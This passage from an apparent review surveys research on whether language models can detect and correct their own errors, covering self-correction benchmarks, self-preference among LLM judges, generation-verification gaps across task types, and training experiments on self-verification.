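Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on the grade-school problems from 18% to about 60%, compared with 80% for "Wait". One added word cannot teach a model arithmetic, so these results are good evidence that the models already had the knowledge they needed.

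It is weaker evidence that "Wait" would help in practice. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, and the word hints at a mistake, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Revision lowered accuracy in that way in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows a writer correcting a mistake. To check this, Tsui counted seven correction words and phrases, including "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several training sets. In five ordinary sets of instructions and answers, the typical example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two sets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 per example. These counts are not adjusted for length, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so the difference relative to length must be smaller.

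Tsui tested the explanation more directly by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy when the errors were in its own message rose from 2% to 36%, even though more than 98% of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics.

Part of the 76.0% comes from a drop in accuracy with errors in the user's message, which makes the ratio look better. That accuracy fell from 80% to 68% on the trivial questions and from 65% to 56% on the grade-school problems. Had it stayed the same, the blind spots on these two datasets would have been 22% and 44% rather than 9% and 35%. The training still clearly helped, but this doesn't establish that missing examples caused the blind spot, since some other kind of training might reduce it too.

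Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had small or negative blind spots. Adding "Wait" closed most of the gap between ordinary models and reasoning models. When the errors were in DeepSeek-V3's own message, adding "Wait" raised its average accuracy from 57% to 90%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% without the added word.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, averaged them separately for errors in the model's message and errors in the user's, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that tracks whose message contains the error.

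Shifting Llama's activations towards the user's side of this direction, at a single layer, raised its accuracy on the grade-school problems from 2% to 26%. A stronger shift raised it to 31%, while random shifts of the same sizes left it at 2% to 3%, so the direction affects whether the model corrects the error. But accuracy was 65% when the error was in the user's message, so the stronger shift closed less than half of the gap. At that strength, Llama sometimes produced the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting a trivial error, as if it were replying to somebody else. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

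### Errors the models had really made

The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, and a model's own errors may be much harder for it to detect. Tsui therefore collected wrong answers that three small models had produced and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as though a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions.

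When the error was planted in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 90% of the grade-school problems and 58% of the PRM800K-SC problems, but with its own mathematical errors it did so only 6.4% of the time. A model's own errors fall on problems it finds hard, whereas many of the planted errors fall on problems it could easily solve. Leaving out the two hardest sources of mathematical problems raised the three models' rates on their own errors, but only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

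Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The other 90% or so are ambiguous, because a model may lack the knowledge or fail to use it in both conditions. Even the smaller share may include lucky second attempts at hard problems. Failure to use knowledge therefore explains a measurable part of these uncorrected errors, but no one has shown that it explains more than a small part.

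### Judging wrong answers without knowing who wrote them

*Self-Correction Bench* changes where an error appears, while *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes which model actually wrote it. Six small open models that can read both images and text answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ an image shows or where an abnormality lies. All six models then judged every wrong answer in a fresh prompt that did not name its author, giving 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

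Because every answer was wrong, every approval was a mistake. Some models approve more answers than others, and some make errors that any judge would find convincing. The researchers used a regression to adjust for both tendencies and isolate the own-error effect. All six models approved their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

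The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model approves 50% of other models' wrong answers, the odds of approval are 0.5/0.5, or 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, the odds that it approves its own comparable errors are 2.32, so it approves 2.32/3.32, or 70%, of them. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it approves about 90%. That is a large effect, but it makes the model about 1.8 times as likely to approve its own errors, not 8.53 times.

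The prompts never identified an answer as the model's own, so a label can't explain why a model favoured its own answer. A more likely cause is that the model has the same misconception when answering and when judging. If it misreads a scan when answering, it will probably misread it the same way when judging, so its earlier answer will look right.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues also supports this. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, they had the model that wrote it answer the question again without seeing its first answer. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, while 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. The 8.3% is close to the rates at which the models in *Self-Correction Bench* fixed their own errors. The models and questions were different, but the similarity suggests that presenting a model's error as a user's may do little more than give the model a second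 attempt.

On these questions, checking an answer by solving the problem again was worse than asking for a verdict. Averaged over the five datasets, the models accepted about 90% of their wrong answers when they solved the problem again, compared with 73% when they were asked for a verdict.

The shared-misconception explanation remains an inference. Jin and colleagues caution that their odds ratios do not identify a mechanism and that an answer's style may contribute. A model could still recognise its own phrasing when the author's name is hidden. The questions also differ, because a model's own wrong answers are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong answers include some on questions it can answer, where it should find errors easier to reject. The regression has a term for each pairing of model and question, which should remove some of this difference but perhaps not all.

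The researchers also tested whether the models simply favour everything they write. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models approved their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the difference was about 10 points. The preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers on average, but excluding one model, Gemma-4, reduces this to about 3 points. Two of the six models had a stronger preference for their own right answers.

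Models' preference for their own right answers is not evidence against shared misconceptions, because a model that interprets an image the same way each time will agree with its earlier answer whether that interpretation is right or wrong.

If judging an answer repeats the original misreading, the check needs a different question. Jin and colleagues built a procedure called MirageCheck to do this. The model first answers again without seeing the answer it had approved. It then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as which side an abnormality is on. It answers that question in a fresh prompt that includes neither answer. Finally, it decides which answer the observation supports, without being told which one is under review.

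MirageCheck raised average balanced accuracy from 55.5% to 61.2%, which is still not far above the chance level of 50%. Medical images may be unusually hard, since in a smaller comparison models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

### Do models favour text they recognise as their own?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing above that of other models. The best-known explanation is that judges recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also tended to prefer them more strongly. A rival explanation from the same year is that judges favour any text they find predictable, which includes their own.

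Both explanations depend on the preference being real, which is difficult to establish. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, each of eight judges ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 positions on average. But a judge that holds a mistaken medical belief will also be convinced by an answer based on that belief, whether or not it recognises the wording as its own.

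Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for a related problem. Judges often choose badly on questions they can't answer, and those are the questions on which their own responses are worse than the alternative. The researchers first measured how strongly a judge preferred its own inferior response to a better one. They then replaced the judge's response with another model's inferior response to the same question and measured again. They counted the judge as favouring itself only if the first preference was stronger than the second.

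Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary tests, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less than they favoured other models' inferior summaries. Each of these tests used between 59 and 173 summaries and relied on GPT-5's judgement of which summary was better. The results remove much of the evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it, but they do not disprove that models can recognise it.

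Some preference remained after the control, mostly in larger models. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answer an average 65% chance of beating the right one. That was 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers to the same questions. The sample was only 58 questions, but here the model favored its own errors in a text-only task.

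Shared misconceptions may not explain the whole effect. The researchers also ran a version that used only responses from other models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise. If a judge prefers its own response to another that reaches the same wrong answer, the preference must come from the reasoning or the wording.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having models choose from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 sentences as story ingredients. They then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7, without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own selections. This preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the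 quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores.

The researchers then labelled the selections. Describing one as "your own" rather than as another language model's raised its score by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true. Most of the judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. In a similar test on research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by less, 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and lowered the scores for feasibility.

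A prompt can therefore make a model more lenient just by telling it that the work is its own. This matters for any system that shows a model its earlier answer and calls it "your previous answer", as two of CriticBench's prompts did. But Chae and colleagues used tasks with no right answers, so their results don't show whether the label would also make a model accept an error it would otherwise reject.

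## How the gaps differ from one kind of task to another

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, models accepted wrong answers about medical images more often than wrong answers about general images. Differences between other kinds of task can be larger, and the same model may be worse at judging answers than at producing them on one kind of question but better on another.

### CriticBench's results by domain

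Lin and colleagues published scores for each of CriticBench's five domains. The table gives average scores, with worked examples in the prompt, for the 15 models that did all three tasks. It also gives the share of supplied answers that were right and the F1 score expected from judging them by coin flip.

| Domain | Answering (accuracy, %) | Judging (F1, %) | Judging by coin flip (F1, %) | Correcting (accuracy, %) | Supplied answers right (%) |
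|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 65.3 | 26.8 | 40.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Symbolic | 70.1 | 49.7 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 65.5 |
| Commonsense | 49.1 | 54.1 | 46.8 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 49.2 | 55.7 | 39.5 | 37.1 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 | 48.3 | 57.1 | 37.1 | 33.5 |

Judging scores were far below answering scores on the algorithmic questions but above them in mathematics and coding. Of the 282 algorithmic questions, 250 are object-counting problems and the rest are word-copying puzzles.

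Tasks also differed in how accurate a model had to be before its corrections helped. Lin and colleagues report that in mathematics, revising the supplied answers improved them only when the model could answer more than 41% of the questions by itself, although only 33.5% of the supplied answers were right. In coding, 37.1% of the supplied answers were right, and revision helped as soon as the model's own accuracy exceeded that figure.

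These thresholds depend on very few models. The main evidence that a model needs 41% accuracy in maths, rather than 34%, is the chat version of the largest LLaMa-2. It answered 36.9% of the maths questions correctly, but its revisions reduced the number of right answers by two, out of 1,304 questions. Phi-2 is an exception to both thresholds. It slightly improved the maths answers even though its own accuracy in maths was only 33.5%, and slightly worsened the coding answers even though its accuracy in coding was 50.2%.

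The change in accuracy after revision is better evidence that the domains differ. In coding, GPT-3.5's own answers were 31 points more accurate than the supplied ones, and its revisions raised accuracy by 25 points. In mathematics, its own answers were 23 points more accurate, but its revisions raised accuracy by only 8. On the algorithmic questions, its own answers were 24 points more accurate, but its revisions lowered accuracy by 8. GPT-4's revisions raised accuracy by 39 points in coding, 30 in mathematics and 12 on the algorithmic questions.

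### Detail and logic

Lin and colleagues explain these results by contrasting tasks that depend on detail with tasks that depend on logic. Their example of a detail task is to repeat "all cars eat gas" four times, dropping the words that start with a vowel on the odd repetitions. The right answer is "cars gas all cars eat gas cars gas all cars eat gas", and a single extra word makes it wrong. Their example of a logic task is to write a function for the volume of a cuboid, which only has to multiply length, width and height. They argue that a wrong answer easily misleads a model on detail tasks but not on logic tasks. Mathematics needs both detail and logic.

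GPT-4's results on the symbolic questions fit this account badly. Lin and colleagues also class these questions, which are about tables, coloured objects and dates, as detail tasks. GPT-4 answered 93.3% correctly, judged answers with an F1 of 90.8%, and scored 92.4% when correcting them.

Misleading wrong answers also cannot explain why GPT-3.5 did worse on the algorithmic questions. Revision lowered its accuracy from 66.0% to 58.2%, so it must have changed at least 12% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

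### Other explanations for the same results

Much of the contrast between domains arises because answering was scored by accuracy and judging by F1. A coin flip would get a higher F1 in mathematics and coding than on the symbolic questions, because more of the supplied answers were wrong. In mathematics and coding, the average judging score was higher than the answering score but 6 to 9 points lower than a coin flip would get. On the symbolic questions, it was lower than the answering score but 9 points higher than a coin flip would get. The scores therefore do not establish that models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, or worse at judging symbolic questions than at answering them.

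The difference in measures does not explain the algorithmic results. GPT-4 answered 94.7% of the algorithmic questions correctly. If it had solved each one again and rejected every supplied answer that differed from its own, at most 5.3% of its verdicts would have been wrong, and its F1 would have been at least 91%. It scored 63.5%. This calculation assumes that the labels depended only on the final answer. CriticBench also marked some answers wrong for faulty reasoning, but that is unlikely to account for so large a shortfall. The correction results can't be explained by a difference in measures either, because answering and correcting are both scored by accuracy.

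The gaps may also depend on how much of the solution a checker has to redo. A count given without working, like the answer "90 cups", takes as much work to check as to produce. To check the word-copying answer, a model has to produce the right sequence and compare it word by word. The cuboid function, however, is a single line that contains everything needed to judge it. This would explain why judging offers no advantage on counting questions, but not why GPT-4 judged worse than it would have by redoing the work.

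Wrong answers also differ in how plausible they look. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". They had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 judge statements about which song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that position in a nearby week than if the researchers had picked it at random from the top ten. The difference was largest for songs from one week before or after, and faded towards five weeks.

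Models may have missed errors on the algorithmic questions because the wrong answers looked plausible. A count that is off by one, for example, looks as reasonable as the right count. Some models missed nearly all the errors. Vicuna-7b's F1 on these questions was 2.0%, the score it would get by flagging two answers, only one of them correctly, when 96 were wrong. However, CriticBench did not measure how plausible its wrong answers were, and plausibility cannot explain why GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones. A model that mistakenly flags right answers as wrong could do that on any kind of task.

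### Facts, computation and taste

Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps into three classes.

- **Factual gaps** come from the difference between recalling something and recognising it. To name a capital, a model has to produce every token of the name, but to judge a proposed capital it only has to choose between "yes" and "no".
- **Computational gaps** arise when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as with Sudoku.
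- **Aesthetic gaps** concern quality. People can recognise how good Shakespeare's writing is without being able to match it, and models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own.

Researchers can measure factual and computational gaps against known answers. Aesthetic gaps are harder to measure because preferences have no answer key. Researchers can also often trace a fact to particular training text, whereas skill at computation seems to come from many scattered examples.

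The argument that checking is easier than solving applies to only some computational tasks, those where finding a solution takes a lot of search but a short procedure can test it. Graph colouring, where no two linked points in a network may have the same colour, meets both conditions. Counting objects does not, because solving and checking both take one pass through the list. Recalling a fact involves no search, and there is no agreed procedure for judging a poem.

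Davidson and colleagues write that solving is "provably harder" than checking for many problems, but nobody has proved this for the Sudoku family. The theory compares the best procedures for solving and checking as problems grow larger, so it does not predict whether a language model will carry out the short checking procedure correctly.

### Puzzles that should be easy to check

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a problem's computational difficulty should have little effect on a model that works mainly by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds, all with answers that a simple program can check.

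In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour a small network. In Blocksworld, it must plan a sequence of moves that puts blocks into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but disguises them with unrelated names, such as "succumb" for one of the actions.

GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it in a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with its critique and the earlier attempts in its context, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a program that never made a mistake. The first four rows of the table give the share of problems solved, and the last two give GPT-4's errors as a judge in a separate test.

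| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program checks, replies only "right" or "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program checks up to 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Wrong solutions that GPT-4 accepted | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |
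| Right solutions that GPT-4 rejected | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |

Checking its own answers helped GPT-4 only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, and its critiques often mentioned links that did not exist. Its verdicts there were 72.4% accurate, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything. GPT-4 was therefore likely to reject a correct solution and go on to produce worse ones.

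The most informative comparison is between the two versions of Blocksworld. GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of correct plans in the original version and 97.1% in the version with disguised names. Computational difficulty cannot explain the increase, because disguising the names does not change how much work it takes to check a plan. The increase fits Stechly and colleagues' argument about retrieval, although a system that reasons could also do worse when the words give it no help.

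The gap was smaller when GPT-4 judged expressions that really did equal 24. It calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%, so in some cases it got the value right and still gave the wrong verdict.

The content of the feedback mattered less than having a reliable judge. Letting GPT-4 make up to 15 independent attempts and having the program pick out any correct one worked about as well as telling GPT-4 that its last attempt was wrong. Naming the first error raised the Blocksworld score from 60% to 87%, but changed the other results by no more than 2 points.

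These results are for a model from 2023. The newer models in Stav and colleagues' tests corrected themselves well on SAT, another problem whose solutions are quick to check, so poor self-checking on such puzzles is not a fixed limit of language models.

### Where filtering a model's own answers helps

Song and colleagues measured their generation-verification gap on mathematics, Sudoku and trivia. The gap is the gain from filtering a model's answers by its own verdicts. They drew 128 answers to each question from base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The models then judged the answers in several ways. In one, they wrote out their reasoning and then scored each answer from 1 to 10. In another, the score was the probability they gave to the word "Correct".

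A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point by filtering. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement and averages the results. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from p to q, its relative gap is

(q − p) / (1 − p)

An improvement from 60% to 70% gives a relative gap of 0.25. An improvement from 96% to 98% gives 0.50, although the gain is only 2 points.

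On grade-school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering with nearly any method, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining when the models judged by reasoning and scoring. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation, with a different slope for each model family. The ordinary gap showed no such trend. Larger models therefore removed a larger share of their remaining errors but did not gain more points of accuracy.

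The Sudoku results were less expected. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, and solutions to these are easy to check. Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved at most 2.1% of the puzzles, and filtering changed that by less than 0.1 percentage points. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%.

At 2.1% accuracy, the 7-billion-parameter model produced an average of nearly three right answers in 128 attempts, so a shortage of right answers does not fully explain why it failed to gain. Song and colleagues suggest that models probably saw many examples of people checking mathematics during training, but few of people checking Sudoku. This explanation would also fit GPT-4's trouble with the disguised version of Blocksworld.

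On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a trivia dataset, filtering changed accuracy by less than one point at every model size. The largest Qwen-2 answered 41.5% correctly and gained 0.3 points from filtering. Song and colleagues had expected this, because they thought answering would depend entirely on whether the model had learned the fact. These figures may understate what the models could do, because they come from scoring answers by the probability of "Correct", a method that was less reliable than written reasoning on mathematics.

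### Recognising a fact that somebody else supplies

Davidson and colleagues found a gap between producing facts and judging them in newer models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They also had the models judge right and wrong values. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it approved the right score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%.

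Its balanced accuracy as a judge was therefore 84%, or 0.68 after correcting for chance. This is still higher than the 0.50 for answering, where a blind guess would almost never be right.

The gap between recalling a value and judging it depended on how much had probably been written about the fact. For the most obscure facts, the models could do neither. For well-covered recent facts they could do both, and the gap appeared in between. The models became able to do both earliest for share prices, and never fully did so for lottery numbers. Making the models reason for longer did not close the gap.

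The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In Song and colleagues' test, a model could choose only among its own answers. If it could not recall a fact, the right answer might not be among them, and the faulty memory that produced the wrong answers might also lead the model to judge them correct. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right value, so the model needed only to recognise it. A model may therefore be useful for checking a fact that a user proposes, even if it cannot improve its own answers by checking them. The models in the two studies also differed greatly in age and size, so differences in how much they knew may explain part of the gap between the results.

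### Hard problems, strong answerers and strong checkers

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which can make a checker look better on one kind than on another. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated difficulty from model strength. They had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. They measured a question's difficulty by how often a range of models answered it correctly, with 64 attempts each.

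Checkers approved right answers more often on easier questions, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers would produce this pattern. On a hard question its own solution is often wrong, so it would often reject right answers. It would still reject most wrong answers, because two wrong answers usually differ. The pattern is evidence that checkers often solve the problem themselves, at least on these questions.

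The strength of the answering model mainly affected how well checkers judged wrong answers. Checkers detected stronger models' errors much less often, which supports the explanation based on plausibility. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where filtering helped more with a stronger checker and less with a stronger answering model. A checker can therefore partly make up for a weaker answering model. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the difference in accuracy between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 shrank by 75.7%.

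Models that solved more problems were generally better at judging answers, but the relation depended on difficulty. It was roughly linear on questions of medium difficulty and nearly flat on easy ones. When the answers came from strong models, or the questions were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a checker than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine datasets, from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to commonsense and social science. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of checker-approved answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. This is the expected improvement from drawing new answers until the checker approves one. In a test with 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts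 allowed than with three.

Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most from checking. The gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked answers from related models, and largest when it checked answers from models in another family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers, and they were more likely to approve wrong answers that they or related models had written.

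Shared misconceptions could explain this, and Lu and colleagues also found that gains shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. But room for improvement probably matters as well. A model that solves 90% of problems can gain at most 10 points by checking itself, while a model that solves half of them can gain up to 50. A strong model's partners from other families are also weaker than it on average, and weaker models' errors are easier to detect.

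Lu and colleagues note that their results appear to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, because the newest reasoning models they tested gained almost nothing from checking themselves. They suggest that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of responses from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These phrases don't prove that the checks were useful, and Kang and colleagues found that most re-checking left the answer unchanged. The conflict is also smaller than it appears, because verifier gain is measured in points of accuracy, while Song and colleagues found that only the relative gap grows with computation.

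The table shows the direction of the gap for each kind of task. The dates are publication dates, and the 2024 studies used models that are now old.

| Kind of task | Direction of the gap | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects and copying words | Judging worse than answering | Lin and colleagues: GPT-4 answered 94.7% correctly, but its F1 as a judge was 63.5%, when solving again would have given at least 91% | 2024 |
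| Coding | Unclear for judging; correction about level with answering for GPT-4 | Lin and colleagues: GPT-4 reached 76.3% when correcting and 74.6% when answering | 2024 |
| Mathematics, own answers | Checking helps larger base models; little gain for newer reasoning models | Song and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | 2024, 2025 |
| Mathematics and logic, other models' answers | Checking helps, most of all across model families | Lu and colleagues | 2025 |
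| Sudoku on a small grid | No gain for small models, a large gain for the largest | Song and colleagues: 8.8% rose to 25.8% for Qwen-2 72B | 2024 |
| Graph colouring and disguised planning | Judging near chance; self-checking lowers accuracy | Stechly and colleagues: GPT-4 rejected over 95% of right solutions | 2024 |
| Ordinary Blocksworld planning | Self-checking helps | Stechly and colleagues: 40% rose to 55% for GPT-4 | 2024 |
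| SAT puzzles | Self-correction helps | Stav and colleagues: five newer models fixed 50% to 100% of their errors | 2026 |
| Trivia, own answers | No gap | Song and colleagues: changes of less than one point | 2024 |
| Facts, supplied answers | Judging better than answering at intermediate coverage | Davidson and colleagues: GPT 5.4 on basketball scores | 2026 |
| Quality of writing | Judging probably better, but without an objective measure | Davidson and colleagues, citing earlier work on models that prefer stronger models' output | 2026 |

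## Training experiments on whether one skill carries over to the others

Stronger models tend to do better at answering, judging and correcting, but this doesn't show that improving one skill improves the others. A larger or newer model has usually had more of every kind of training, so all three skills could improve together without affecting one another.

Training experiments test more directly whether one skill carries over to another. Researchers make two copies of a model, train one only to solve problems and the other only to judge solutions, and then test both copies on both tasks. If the copy trained to solve problems also judges better than the original model, some of what it learned has carried over. Li and colleagues' consistency training can't show this, because it trained the model on answers and verdicts together.

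Even in a clean experiment, training a model to judge solutions may also give it a lot of practice at solving problems, because it can judge a solution by solving the problem again.

### Practice at solving and practice at judging

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, which Chen, Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, comes closest to this design. They used three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each copy on mathematics for 1,000 steps with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

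The copies that practised solving wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded those whose final answer matched the known one. The training compares each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a right solution scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

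The copies trained to judge also wrote solutions, but received no reward for correct ones. The researchers used the known answers to label these solutions, dropped problems on which every attempt had failed, and picked equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The model then judged each solution and received a reward if its verdict was correct.

In the table, the share of problems solved and the response length are averages over six mathematics tests. The verdicts are on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The brackets show the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

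| Model size | Practice | Problems solved | Tokens per response | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | – | – | 45.58% |
| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 45.95% (+0.37) |
| 1.5B | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.31% (+16.73) |
| 3B | None | – | – | 59.82% |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.19% (−4.63) |
| 3B | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.69% (+5.87) |
| 7B | None | – | – | 64.46% |
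| 7B | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.84% (+4.38) |
| 7B | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.50% (+5.04) |

On average across the tests, the copies that practised judging solved about as many problems as those that practised solving. At the largest size, the judging copy did better on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but worse on the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition (11.7% against 18.1%).

Matching the solving copy would mean little if practice at solving had barely improved it. The main comparison has no scores for the untrained models, but a separate test of the 1.5B model does. In that test, each model wrote several solutions to each problem, and its most common answer was scored. The untrained model averaged 23.1% over four sets of problems, the solving copy 23.4% and the judging copy 25.1%. Scoring only the most common answer can hide an improvement in single answers, but at this size the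 solving copy seems to have been easy to match.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve does not bring a corresponding improvement in judging, while training it to judge does improve solving. The verification scores support the first half of that conclusion at 1.5B and 3B. They fit it worst at 7B, the largest size, where training to solve gave 87% of the gain that training to judge gave. Three sizes are too few to tell whether training to solve helps judging more as models grow.

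The large gain at 1.5B may also come partly from the model favouring one verdict less. Before training, it scored 45.58%, which is lower than it would have scored by always giving the more common verdict. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions would discourage this bias, which could raise the score even if the model became no better at finding errors.

### Why might judging practice improve solving?

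The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to judge notices its mistakes while it reasons. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on 1,545 problems as opening steps with mistakes inserted, then had the models continue from those steps. The copy trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model or the copy trained to solve, which did only slightly better than the untrained model.

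This is good evidence that judging practice carries over to recovering from errors, although a model could also succeed by ignoring the faulty steps and starting again. Judging practice would teach a model to start again if it consists largely of solving problems again. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the researchers', because the judging copies could reason freely before giving a verdict and so could have solved the problems again.

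Chen and colleagues also attribute the shorter responses to better judgment about when to check, which would let a model skip useless checks. At 7B, the judging copy used about a quarter as many tokens as the solving copy. But without the untrained model's figures, we can't tell how much judging practice shortened the responses and how much solving practice lengthened them.

The trained verdicts helped somewhat in choosing between answers. Combining its verdicts with a majority vote raised the 1.5B judging copy's average over the four sets of problems by 1.5 points. More than half of that gain came from one set, where the score rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more problem out of 30. Adding verdicts lowered the average for the untrained model and the solving copy.

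Alternating between the two kinds of practice gave the best average at two of the three model sizes, with 22.7% at 1.5B and 40.3% at 7B. At 3B it averaged 29.4%, no better than judging practice alone. The researchers tested only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and left open whether the results hold for larger models or other subjects.

### Learning invented facts

A mathematics problem tests calculation as well as knowledge, which makes it hard to tell what a model learned. Davidson and colleagues avoided this by inventing 150 facts in areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could not have seen these facts before, so the researchers knew exactly how much the models had read about them.

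They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training text stated each fact in ten ways, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and contained no questions or verdicts. The experiment therefore trained neither skill directly, and measured how soon the models could use the same new knowledge for each skill.

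All the models became able to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a time, a model could judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure with accuracy well above chance, but it almost never named the right cure when asked. This gap later closed in every model except the smallest Phi-4, where it remained to the end of training. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training text, fell steadily throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

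Verification may have come first partly because its test was easier. The researchers asked both whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model could not pass by always saying yes. But the false pairings described in the paper's appendix join an invented name to something real, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, and a model could reject that using what it already knew about malaria. To produce "Hoibalbali", it needs to have learned the whole name and which disease it belongs to.

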